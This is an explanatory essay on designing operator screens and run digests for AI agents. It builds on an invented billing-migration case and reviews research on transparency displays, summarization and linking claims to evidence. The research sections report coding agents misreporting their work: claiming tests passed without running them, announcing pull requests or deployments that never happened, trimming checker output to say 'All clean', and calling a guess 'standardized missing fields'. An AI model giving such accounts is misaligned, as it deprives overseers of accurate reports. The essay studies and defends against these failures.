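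The time of the last update is hard to interpret without the normal interval. A run that has been silent for 40 minutes may be copying a large batch or may have crashed, so "last update 40 minutes ago, usually every 5" is much more useful than the time alone. Some evidence suggests that an unexplained time does harm. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy while an agent recommended route changes. When the agent gave its reason, such as dense fog, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When it added that the report was an hour old, the improvement disappeared. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail had created ambiguity, which seems right, since someone who learns that a fog report is an hour old still doesn't know whether the fog has cleared.

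Operators can interpret spending only if they can also see progress. An agent that has spent $38 and copied all the records is within budget, but one that has spent $38 copying the first tenth is on course to spend $380.

The last field separates a run that has hit a fault from one that needs a person. Ethylene plants have a close equivalent. *Building an Effective Operator Interface for Complex APC Applications* describes ExxonMobil Chemical plants that have too many software controllers for anyone to watch on individual displays, so operators start from an overview. The paper emphasizes showing the constraints that currently limit how much the plant can produce, because operators of a plant running near capacity most want to know these. For an agent, the equivalent is whatever is holding up the run.

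All six fields can look normal while the agent does the wrong thing. At 2 a.m. the migration was on schedule and under budget, but the agent was filling in dollars. Apart from the goal, the fields mainly show whether the system is running. The first screen needs a separate line showing whether the work is correct, based on a source other than the agent.

One source for the migration is a short program that compares the two databases. It can count the records that have a currency in the new database but not in the old one, and it would return 1,300 whatever the agent reported. It could not tell which of those currencies are wrong, because the old database has none to compare them with. The line about correctness therefore needs at least three possible values: the work passed a check, the work failed a check, or no check covered it. A single green light for the whole run would hide the fact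 that some work was never checked.

### The next consequential step

The operator needs to see the next step that reaches other people, costs real money or is hard to reverse, even if it is 50 commands away. The agent's very next command is seldom worth a line. Yocco's list of such steps in *Designing For Agentic AI* is similar, but also includes sharing information with other systems. For these steps he wants a plain-language preview, such as "Cancel flight AA123 to San Francisco", instead of the underlying command and its booking code.

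A good preview of the switch has four parts. The first is the step itself, moving live traffic to the new database. The second is the expected effect, that customers will start to receive bills from the new records. The preview has to spell this out because "live traffic" conveys it only to people who know the system. The third is the uncertainty, here an unknown number of wrong currencies among 1,300 records. The fourth is the last moment to object, which in the migration is the switch. If an agent will go ahead without waiting for approval, the preview needs a clock time, as in "sends the invoices at 9:00 unless you stop it." Yocco likewise asks for a time limit to be shown when an undo option will expire, with a notice such as "Undo available for 15 minutes."

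Yocco also suggests numerical targets, which he calls representative benchmarks, but he gives no data to support them. One is that users accept more than 85% of plans without editing them. Teams should be wary of this target, because users who approve every plan unread would reach 100%. Another is a correlation above 0.8 between the agent's stated confidence and the rate at which users accept its plans. This target has a similar flaw, because users could meet it by accepting whatever a confident agent proposes, even when it is wrong.

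Nielsen suggests that an AI system give its answer first and show its uncertainty only on request. Experiments on how much an agent should reveal give some reason to disagree, at least when the operator has to accept or reject a plan.

### What added transparency did in experiments

Many of these experiments use a model from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as a quality of the interface, namely how well it lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. They divide the information into three levels, modeled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

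- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. The agent has finished copying and proposes to switch live traffic.
- Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. It entered dollars because the field was blank.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain this is. Bills will go out in dollars, and some may be wrong.

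These levels are kinds of information, not screen layers, so all three can appear on the first screen. They also don't build on each other as Endsley's levels do. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

The model is meant to help operators accept an agent's correct proposals and reject its incorrect ones. More transparency should therefore lower trust in an unreliable agent. Chen and colleagues also expected it to increase workload, because operators would have more to read.

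#### Unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports the most encouraging test. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle, and an agent recommended a first plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

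The basic display showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasoning about factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed what the agent was unsure of, using faded graphics and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." Bhaskara reports the rates for the last two displays and their gains over the first, so the top row is calculated by subtracting the gains from those rates.

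| Display | Accepted the plan when it was right | Rejected the plan when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan alone | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing reasoning helped people judge right and wrong plans about equally. Showing uncertainty as well raised correct decisions by only two percentage points for right plans but 14 for wrong ones. Out of 100 wrong plans, people would have accepted 45 with the basic display, 33 when reasoning was added, and 19 when uncertainty was added too. They took no longer to decide, and their workload did not rise, contrary to what Chen and colleagues had expected.

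This is good evidence for putting a specific doubt next to an approval button. It is weaker evidence about a digest written by an agent, because the information displayed about the agent's reasoning and uncertainty was always accurate, even when the agent's plans were wrong. Participants also saw a wrong recommendation in more than a third of missions, so they had much more reason to stay alert than an operator whose agent has run without trouble for a month.

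#### Mixed results elsewhere

The other experiments in Bhaskara's review are less consistent. Selkowitz and colleagues had people monitor a simulated robot traveling with a squad of soldiers, and paused the simulation to test their understanding with questions. People who saw both the robot's reasoning and its predicted outcomes understood it better than those who saw only the reasoning. When the display also included uncertainty, shown as half-transparent blocks and blurred areas on a map, the advantage was no longer statistically detectable.

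In a route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues, people who saw only color-coded routes wasted the most fuel. People who saw the reasoning behind the routes used less fuel than people who saw both the reasoning and predictions, and battery use did not differ. Stowers and colleagues tested a display that showed what the agent was unsure about and how it handled that uncertainty. In one example, the agent did not know how long a search would take, so it assumed a quick one. People accepted correct plans most often with this display but rated it the least usable, though Bhaskara notes that Stowers and colleagues did not report whether either difference was significant. The same format would suit the billing case, where the agent didn't know the currencies and assumed dollars.

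Showing operators more of what automation is doing may not help when the automation acts as an agent. In *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three experiments with licensed nuclear control room crews in full simulators. In the first two, crews performed better when the plant's small automatic devices were made visible, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe combinations of actions. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent. An AI agent on an overnight job is much more like the procedure automation than like an interlock.

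One difference may be that a symbol can completely show a controller's state, while a procedure has a history and a purpose that need interpretation. The experiments did not test this guess.

In their 2020 review, Skraaning and colleagues call it premature to treat the three-level model as verified or validated. The evidence was strongest for task performance and trust, but even that was inconsistent. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and any effects on situation awareness were small. They also note that different teams, and sometimes a single design, put different content under the same level. A reported benefit of level 3 can therefore come from predictions in one study and from fog warnings in another.

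The model is still a useful checklist for a first screen, because a team that goes through it will notice if it has left out the agent's reasons or expected results. But the checklist isn't a reason to include every item. Mercado and colleagues showed operators an uncertainty that affected the choice between two plans, and the operators used it. A first screen should include that kind of uncertainty and leave the rest for lower screens.

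### Two levels or four

Nielsen advises designers to use no more than two levels. He estimates that each additional level halves discoverability, though he acknowledges he hasn't measured this. By that estimate, people would find an item on the fourth level one-eighth as often as one on the first.

Process plants use more levels. ISA-101, an industry standard for operator displays, describes four: an overview of everything the operator is responsible for, a working display for each unit, detailed displays of equipment, and diagnostic displays. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a plant's units and pumps stay in place for years and operators learn where each display is. An operator may see a particular agent's run, such as a migration, only once, and so has little time to learn a deep hierarchy.

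Results from a 2004 experiment at NOVA Chemicals favor layered plant displays. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) describes how 21 professional operators at one ethylene site handled simulated faults based on past incidents. Ten used a traditional console with eight screens, each holding a single window. Eleven used a newer design that showed several levels of detail side by side, based on research by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a Honeywell-led group.

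| Measure | Traditional display | Layered display |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the fault before the first alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Dealt with the fault successfully | 70% | 96% |
| Average time to finish | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

Operators with the newer design were also more consistent in how long they took. The research team estimated from past incidents that better displays could save the plant about $800,000 a year.

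Some of these very large differences may have little to do with layers. Each group came from a different unit and used the interface it already knew on a simulator of that unit. The team matched the faults and considered the operators equally skilled, but differences in the units or the operators' training could have affected the results. The newer design also had continuous trend graphs, sparing use of color, and alarms built into the navigation. The trend graphs alone might account for much of the early detection.

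The article's author, Jamie Errington, works for the consultancy Human Centered Solutions. *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (Errington, DeMaere and Wade, 2005), a related conference paper, had two co-authors from NOVA Chemicals, one of whom had become a partner in the consultancy by the time it appeared. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but an independent team has more reason to look for flaws.

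The layered console showed operators the overview and the detail together, and when they moved to a new part of the plant on one display, other displays showed the matching detail. A laptop screen is too small for this. The nearest substitute is to link each statement on the first screen directly to its evidence, so that the operator can reach the 1,300 currencies in one click without going through a menu of batches.

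Two levels are enough for a single agent, with the raw log available from the second. An operator with a dozen agents needs a third level above these, a list of runs with the ones waiting for a decision first. A long run does not need extra levels just because it has many stages. Nielsen separates phases, such as launch, interruption and handoff, from levels. When a run moves to a new phase, the first screen should change its contents and keep its layout.

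### The billing screen in 30 seconds

Here is a first screen for the migration, as the operator would see it in the morning:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Goal | Move all 48,000 billing records to the new database. |
| State | Copying finished at 3:40. Waiting for you since then. $38 spent of $60. |
| Next | Switch live invoices and payments to the new database, if you approve. |
| Problems | 1,300 records had no currency. The agent assumed US dollars, without instructions. Customers who pay in other currencies will get wrong bills. Number affected: unknown. The agent skipped 212 records, which are missing from the new database. |
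| Checks | One batch failed its count check, then passed after a retry. No check covers currency. |
| Last chance | Until the switch, you can restore the snapshot from before the run. Afterwards, you cannot. |
| Options | Approve, refuse, send back for correction, or restore the snapshot. |

Including the labels on the left, this comes to 119 words. The currency problem takes up 25, more than any other item, because it is the fact most likely to change the decision. The options come last so an operator reading from the top sees the reasons against approving before the approve button.

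Nielsen's briefing test is whether a returning user can absorb the status, the spending and the pending decisions in 30 seconds. The screen just passes, taking the full 30 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. This shorter one also passes: "Migration complete. All checks pass. $38 of $60 spent. Approve the switch?" It takes about three seconds to read and covers everything in the test, but it leads the operator to send out wrong bills. The test can catch a screen that is too long, but not one that leaves out something important.

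To test the first screen, the team shows it to an operator for 30 seconds, hides it, and asks what will happen after approval, what might be wrong, and how long the operator can still go back. Yocco suggests a similar recall test, in which people list the steps of a plan ten seconds after it disappears. But recall alone doesn't show that an operator has understood the problem, so the last question should be what they would do now, and why. An operator who would approve the switch fails, however much they remember. Someone who refuses every switch would pass, so the team also needs a second screen where approval is correct, taken from a run in which the old database had listed dollars for all 1,300 records.

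## Writing the digest of recent events

The first screen for the billing migration lists two problems, a failed check and a deadline, selected from 620 log entries. The agent could select them as it finishes, a second model could read the record afterwards, a program could apply fixed rules to the log, or a person could read the log and write notes. These methods tend to fail in different ways, as the 1,300 records without a currency illustrate.

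| Author | A plausible line about the currencies | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | "Standardized missing fields." | The agent took the guess for routine tidying and reports it that way. |
| A second model | "Set blank currencies to USD, the company default." | Nothing in the record mentions a company default. |
| Fixed rules | "1,300 rows: currency changed from blank to USD." | The count is right, but nothing marks the change as a guess. |
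| A person | No line at all | The person had started skimming before reaching the entry. |

Most of the research is on the agent as author, and nearly all of it is on coding agents.

### How much of its work an agent reports

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' final messages with logs of what the agents did. It uses SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions that developers recorded in their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 actions, such as reading a file or running a command. About 83% of them come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

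A language model split each report into separate claims. Software then matched claims to log entries by file name or command where it could, and a model made the match where it couldn't. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim matches) / (all actions in the log)

The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. If the four claims match four different actions, omission is 1 − 4/59 = 0.93. Mean omission across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log was 0.906, so the reports referred to about one action in eleven on average.

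An omission score of 0.93 is the lowest that a four-claim report on 59 actions can reach, so it does not by itself show that agents keep quiet about most of their work. Each claim can match only one action, which makes the score depend heavily on the number of claims. If a billing log has 300 entries, each recording the copying of one batch of records, "Copied all 300 batches" is accurate and complete, yet it would match one entry and leave 299 omissions. The agent could improve its score by listing the batches one at a time, but that would ruin the digest. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report has to be shorter than a log, and say the interesting questions are how much shorter it is and what it leaves out. The omission score mainly measures how much shorter it is.

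Their recoverability score has a similar weakness. A model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or executing, with instructions not to pad the list with plausible guesses. The score compares this list with the log:

F1 = 2 × (actions on the list that match the log by type) / (actions on the list + actions in the log)

The mean was 0.202 and the median 0.143. A model that correctly listed four of 59 actions would score 8/63, or 0.13, so the typical result is about what a short, accurate report would get.

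Reports' omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions, after adjusting for the number of actions and claims. An operator therefore can't use a report's completeness to judge whether the work needs correction.

### Reports that lean toward the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether an agent that has abandoned its plan reports the plan instead of what it did. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types and measured how much each pair had in common. LCS below stands for longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed.

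divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (steps in the plan)

repair = LCS(report, plan) / (steps in the report) − LCS(report, log) / (steps in the report)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it, then stops, but reports completing all three steps. The log has two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1/3. The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive repair score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

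Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was zero and 39% of scores were positive, so reports did not generally lean toward the plan. However, they leaned toward it more as execution diverged further from it, with a correlation of 0.55 between divergence and repair. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed this relationship.

Some of that relationship follows from the formulas. When the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair cannot rise above zero. The maximum possible repair score increases with divergence, so a positive correlation could appear even if agents had no tendency to fall back on their plans. But the formulas don't force reports to resemble the plan when divergence is high, and in the sessions that diverged most, the reports mostly did resemble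 it. The drift is probably real in those sessions, though the correlation is a poor measure of its size.

This is especially dangerous for an operator who wrote or approved the plan. If the billing agent planned to check the currencies but then dropped the step, its report might still list the check, and the operator would expect to see it there.

### False reports of progress

A digest can also include events that never happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether the log supported each claim, then coded 99 of the harder cases by hand to check its judgments. The model did poorly on these cases. It accepted 66 of the claims, while the hand coding accepted 36, and the two gave the same verdict on 55. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, only the model accepted the claim.

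The judge had rated 35.3% of the claims as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report the figure but rightly draw no conclusion from it. A team that plans to have one model vet another's digests should run the same test first, since a lenient judge would approve many of the lines it was supposed to catch.

The hand-coded cases include unsupported claims that the judge missed or might have missed. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but the log had no command that created one.

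In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied false progress reports through developers' complaints. They collected 20,574 coding sessions, including most of SWE-chat, so their evidence overlaps with Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's. They used a model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

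In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. In one, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a task was completely finished and working, and it replied that all ten parts were done. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column. In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent said it had met a condition the developer had set, but the session showed that it hadn't.

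The 22.58% is a share of the problems that developers noticed, so it doesn't measure how many reports are false. A developer who believes a false report won't complain about it, so it never enters the data. Misreporting grew as a share of all problems between February 2025 and April 2026, while problems of every kind became rarer per message. But Tang and colleagues found no statistically detectable growth when they looked at code-editor and command-line sessions separately. Misreporting was more common at the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks, and those sessions came mostly from the later months. Much of the increase may therefore come from the shift toward command-line use.

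*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of how often reports are false. The researchers randomly sampled SWE-chat sessions, chose one report from each, and checked its claims by hand against the earlier record. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent's work had achieved, often after the agent had done something real. One agent sent off a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version. Another cut a code checker's output down to a line showing that the check had run and reported "All clean", but a later run found a formatting error.

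A digest line about a check has to include what the check covered. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that successfully started a plugin with a simulated program and assured the user that it would start normally, but the real program hung. They suggest reporting the successful test, stating that the program was simulated, and adding that startup in the real program still needs checking.

### What agents can say when asked

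Agents' reports usually omit information that the agents could give if asked. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stopped an agent at four points in each of 37 coding tasks and asked it about the state of the work, such as what had failed or what it had decided. The agent scored 93.6%. A separate model scored 92.7% when it read the full record, but 52.0% when it read only the user's instructions and the agent's reports.

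In one case, an agent found a risk in a repair to Django, a framework for building websites, but left it out of its progress reports. On sites with certain custom user accounts, someone who changed their password could get a server error on their other devices instead of being logged out normally.

This method avoids the one-action limit in the omission score, because one sentence about 300 batches can answer several questions. Its weakness is that a model wrote the questions from the full record, and a supervisor might not care about all the answers. Two models, including the one that wrote the questions, each marked some questions as important for supervision. The gap between the reports and the full record was still about 36 points on the questions that both models marked.

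The largest loss came from facts that the reports mentioned with too little detail to answer the question. Two human annotators put these at 55% and 59% of the missing information. When Xu and colleagues added bare mentions to the reports, the scores did not change. Adding supporting evidence raised scores 19 points above those with bare mentions, although the researchers knew the answers when they chose that evidence. "Standardized missing fields" is also a bare mention, since an operator who reads it can't tell that bills may go out in the wrong currency.

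### A second model, fixed rules or a person

A second model can read the whole log after the run, when the outcome is known. In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, rewriting the reports from the full record raised the score from 67% to 75% at about the same length. The original reports therefore used their space poorly, but the improvement may not be due to the change of author, since the agent might have done as well with the same instructions.

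*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) shows what models tend to add when they summarize an agent's history. An agent on a long job eventually has more history than its model can read at once, so the surrounding software has a model summarize the earlier part, and the agent continues from the summary. Min and Chen examined 667 summaries from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, where the same model was both agent and summarizer. They had another model check whether each entry had a source in the agent's tool output or the previous summary.

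Entries for exact identifiers, such as names and codes, lacked a source in 3.4% of cases, compared with 21.0% for decisions and 67.7% for open to-do items. Min and Chen call these figures upper bounds because the checking model was strict. The definition was also strict, since an entry that only restated the user's request counted as having no source.

Some unsourced entries led to failures. In one run, a user asked an agent to text movie titles to a friend, Leslie, as Leslie had requested. The summary mentioned only sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analyzed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry, and 25 of those entries had no support or contradicted a tool's output. They don't say how often successful runs followed unsupported entries, so the figures can't show how dangerous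 such an entry is.

Their remedy is to delete entries without a source, and it raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts. An operator's digest needs a different filter. It should accept the agent's commentary as evidence of what the agent assumed, but not that the assumption was right. "Assumed US dollars" describes a decision by the agent that no tool returned, so a filter like theirs could delete the most important line in the night's digest.

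Fixed rules are the safest way to count records. A rule that compares two databases will find the same 212 missing records every time. But it finds only what its author thought to look for, and a change in the log's format can make it return zero without warning. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on using language models to analyze logs, finds that the most effective summarizers don't work directly on raw logs. In practice, this means using rules to select and organize the entries before a model writes about them.

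A person knows things that aren't in the log, such as which customers are in Japan. In the intensive care experiment, only the summaries that clinicians wrote did better than graphs, but they took a lot of time to write. A person reading all 620 billing entries will probably tire and start to skim, and one who knows the system well may leave out a fact because it seems obvious.

A sensible arrangement is to have rules produce the counts and the agent answer fixed questions about what it assumed and what it couldn't find. A second model with access to the full log writes the sentences, and a person compares a sample of the digests with their logs.

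### From events to episodes to digest

A run that lasts a week can produce a log too long for any model to read in one go. The usual solution is hierarchical summarization, which means summarizing the parts and then summarizing the summaries. In 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic used it to look for spam, fraud and other misuse after giving its model Claude the ability to operate a computer. Their system worked in three steps:

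1. A model summarized each interaction between a user and Claude. The original could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read. The summary took a few hundred, and recorded what the user wanted and what happened in the real world.
2. A model read up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It described the kinds of activity and any possible harm, and cited representative interactions.
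3. A human reviewer read the result. If it seemed to show a violation, the reviewer opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Reading the summaries together can expose a pattern that no single interaction shows. For example, someone who asks Claude to click a button might be testing a website or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers.

Anthropic's staff compared the first-level summaries with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm, allowing for minor defects. The second level was harder to measure. Reviewers found its summaries highly reliable, but under the procedure Sumers and colleagues describe, they opened the originals only after a summary had indicated a problem. This works well for finding false alarms, but it would miss any violation a summary had left out, because nobody would open the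 interactions behind it. For an operator, a missed problem is usually worse than a false alarm, so random checks need to include runs with clean digests.

For an agent's run, the first level covers episodes, which are stretches of related events such as exporting the records or copying one batch. Suppose again that the billing agent copied its records in 300 batches, with the records that had blank currencies spread evenly among them.

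| Level | What it contains about the currencies |
|---|---|
| Events | 300 copy commands, each writing "USD" into about four records |
| Episodes | For one batch: "Copied 160 records, filled in four blank fields." For the next: "Copied 160 records." |
| Digest | "Copied 300 batches with minor cleanup." |

Four blank fields in a batch of 160 look trivial, so a summary of that batch can reasonably omit them. The problem is visible only in the total of 1,300. The model that writes the digest can't calculate that total, even if told to be more careful, because it never reads the log and some of the episode summaries leave out the counts. The team has to count the blank fields in the whole log before summarizing starts and give the total to that model.

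Each extra level of summary can lose more information. If each level keeps a given fact 90% of the time and the losses are independent, the fact remains after two levels 81% of the time and after three levels 73% of the time.

Repeatedly merging summaries can also multiply false statements. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) found that summaries of court documents and books of more than 100,000 tokens were generally more faithful when the merging model also received relevant passages from the original. They used older Llama 3.1 models, and newer models probably invent less, but a merging model that receives only summaries still has no way to detect a false statement in one of them.

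Min and Chen found that only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-do items in one summary reappeared in the next. The summarizer invented new ones each time, so there were always about four. Removing them from the first level once would not have solved the problem.

It is therefore safer to pass unusual items to the digest unchanged and let the model condense only the routine work around them. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) gives instructions for a summarizer that try to prevent both kinds of error. The summarizer has to keep explicit constraints, the current state, decisions still in effect, file versions and pending items. It also attaches a source identifier to each fact, which a dashboard could turn into an evidence link. If there is too little evidence or the exact wording matters, it flags that a summary is not enough.

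### What has to survive compression

Xu and colleagues identified the most important facts about a run by asking whether leaving a fact out could change the user's instructions or judgment. Their examples include failures, assumptions, remaining risks and unexpected actions. A digest should keep six kinds of item, however short it gets. The detail about the search is new here and, like the rest of the case, invented.

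| Always keep | In the billing migration | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the plan | Planned to copy 48,000 records, copied 47,788 | Comparison of plan and log |
| Assumptions | US dollars for 1,300 records | The agent, in answer to a direct question |
| Things sought and not found | Searched customer accounts for the currencies, found none | The log and the agent |
| Skipped items | 212 records | A rule |
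| Failed and repeated checks | One count check failed, then passed | A rule |
| Irreversible actions | None so far | A rule with a list of such actions |

Failed searches are easy to forget because nothing came of them. They matter partly because agents often guess after a search fails. One agent, for example, estimated an aquarium's youth ticket price after failing to find the real price. If software lists every search with no result, the summarizer has good places to look for guesses. The digest should also include where the agent looked, or the operator may take "not found" to mean that the information doesn't exist.

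For a repeated check, the digest should give the number of attempts and what changed between them. A pass on the second try after a dropped connection is seldom worrying, but the operator needs to know if the check passed on the ninth try because the agent loosened it.

Irreversible actions are rare enough that the digest can list every one. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 of the 355,942 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, or about one for every five sessions. Such a pattern finds only the commands written into it, so a team whose agent can send email or make payments has to add those actions.

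Giving the summarizer a list of headings helps less than one might expect. Xu and colleagues added two kinds of summary to existing reports, one free-form and one targeting the categories that earlier reports tended to omit. At similar lengths, the targeted summaries scored 2.4 points higher. But when the researchers had whole reports rewritten from the full record, targeting made no detectable difference. Fixed headings are still worth having because the author has to write something under each one, even if it is "none found" or "not checked".

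A team that scores its digests should count missing items as well as false statements, because otherwise an agent could score well by saying almost nothing. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding only the absence of false claims favors omission.

### Two digests of the billing night

Both digests below describe the same night. The bad one resembles what an agent might write about a job it believes went well.

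| Bad digest | Good digest |
|---|---|
| Exported the billing records and reviewed their structure. | (No line) |
| Standardized missing fields. | Entered US dollars for 1,300 records with no currency, without instructions. Searched the customer accounts for the right currencies and found none. Did not search old invoices. |
| Successfully copied the records to the new database. | Copied 47,788 of 48,000 records. Skipped the other 212, and the log gives no reason. |
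| Resolved a minor batch issue. All checks pass. | One batch failed its count check, then passed after a second copy. No check covers currency. |
| The new database is ready for the switch. | Took no irreversible action. Waiting for permission to switch live traffic. |

The bad digest has 35 words and the good one has 69, so the good one takes the operator about eight seconds longer to read at 240 words a minute. Both would get the same omission score, 1 − 6/620, or 0.99, because each contains six claims that could match a log entry.

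The export line is true, but no decision depends on it. Dropping it makes room for the currencies.

"Standardized missing fields" is also loosely true, and an operator could read it and approve the switch without questioning it. The good version gives the number of records, the value the agent entered and the fact that nobody had asked for it. From the sentence about invoices, the operator learns what to try next with the remaining $22. A rule can supply that sentence when no log entry involves the invoices, but someone has to know that invoices are worth checking.

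"Successfully copied the records" is false for 212 of them. The good version gives both totals, so the operator can see the gap, and notes that the reason is missing. Otherwise, a summarizing model might supply a plausible reason, such as duplicate records, and the operator would have no cause to investigate.

The line about checks is accurate, since they all pass, but an operator will probably assume they covered the currencies, which no check examined. "Minor" is the agent's opinion of a fault whose cause it only suspects, and it wrote "resolved" on the assumption that the retry fixed the fault. The good version describes what happened without judging how serious it was.

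"Ready for the switch" is a recommendation phrased as a fact. The agent can confirm only that it has stopped and needs permission. It hasn't established how many of those 1,300 customers pay in dollars, so it can't determine whether the database is ready.

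## Linking each statement to its evidence

An operator cannot tell from the line "Successfully copied the records" that it is false. An evidence link connects a statement to the record that supports or contradicts it, so the operator can check the statement without searching 620 log entries.

Each statement has to link to a record the agent did not write. If "All checks pass" links to a message where the agent says the checks passed, the operator has read the same claim twice. The log is better evidence because, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out, the surrounding software, not the agent, records each action as it happens.

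A trace can look like a record of what the agent did without being one. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) attributes most of the invented tool use it measured to software that accepts a command and a final answer in one piece of model output. The answer can then report a result even though the command never ran, and a trace built from the agent's text would show both the command and the result. Similarly, if the agent writes a file called "test results", the log proves only that the agent wrote the file, so the link should go to the test run.

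The team also has to keep the log where the agent can't edit it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for every call, and any later change to the receipt invalidates the signature. If the agent reports five results and the receipt records three, the software detects the mismatch.

The one exception is a statement about what the agent assumed or intended, which should link to the agent's commentary.

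### Action claims and outcome claims

An action claim is a report that something was done, such as "edited the file", and an outcome claim is a report that a result holds, such as "all tests pass". Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from agents' reports, 63% were about actions, 32% were about outcomes, and 5% were statements that the agent had not done something.

A claim that an agent performed an action should link to the call that performed it. One agent in the data reported pushing its changes to a remote server, but the log contained only file reads, three edits and a status check. The claim fails because there is no push to link to.

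An outcome claim should link to the check that verified the result. The log entry for an edit shows only that the agent changed the file, not that the bug is gone. If a report includes "All tests pass" and the log has no test run, the screen must mark the claim as unverified rather than false, since the tests might well pass.

The check also has to come after the last change it covers. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compares the coding agents' completion reports with their recorded actions. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. Four of these covered code that had never run in its final form. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records, so claims of full completion need more checking.

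*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies this timing rule to coding agents and accepts "verified" only if a relevant check ran after the final change to the source code. A single AI reviewer confirmed violations in 22 of 510 complete runs in one condition and 32 of 510 in another. It could not decide two cases, both from a task with a deliberately broken web link. The link checker correctly reported an error, but its output did not show that the new behavior was correct.

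No single log entry can show that the agent did *not* do something. If the summary says the agent did not change a file, software has to search the whole log for any action on that file, and the link should open that search. The search can still miss a change made by a script that the agent ran.

### From a digest line to a log entry

The linking procedure has five steps:

1. Split the digest into claims. "One batch failed its count check, then passed after a second copy" contains a failure, a copy and a pass, and any of them could be false on its own.
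2. Find candidate records. Software searches the log for the file names, commands and record numbers in the claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich settled 45% of their claims with rules of this kind and sent most of the others to a model.
3. Judge support. Ordinary code can compare numbers and names. A model has to judge looser wording, and a person should check a sample of its verdicts, since the model in their study accepted far more claims than hand coding did.
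4. Show one of three states. A claim is supported if a record shows what it states, contradicted if a record shows otherwise, and not found if no record settles it. For an outcome claim, "not found" appears on the screen as "unverified".
5. Open the record at the relevant line, along with the command, its output and the entries just before it.

Even crude code can catch errors in the third step. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) took ten fixes that agents in a live system had reported and checked whether the named code existed and whether anything called it. Four of the ten failed. Ten is too few to estimate a failure rate, but the check takes almost no resources to run.

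The three states describe the statement, not the work it reports on. "One batch failed its count check" is a supported statement about a failure, so a dashboard that colors supported statements green would mark this bad news green. Labeling the states with plain words instead of colors avoids this problem.

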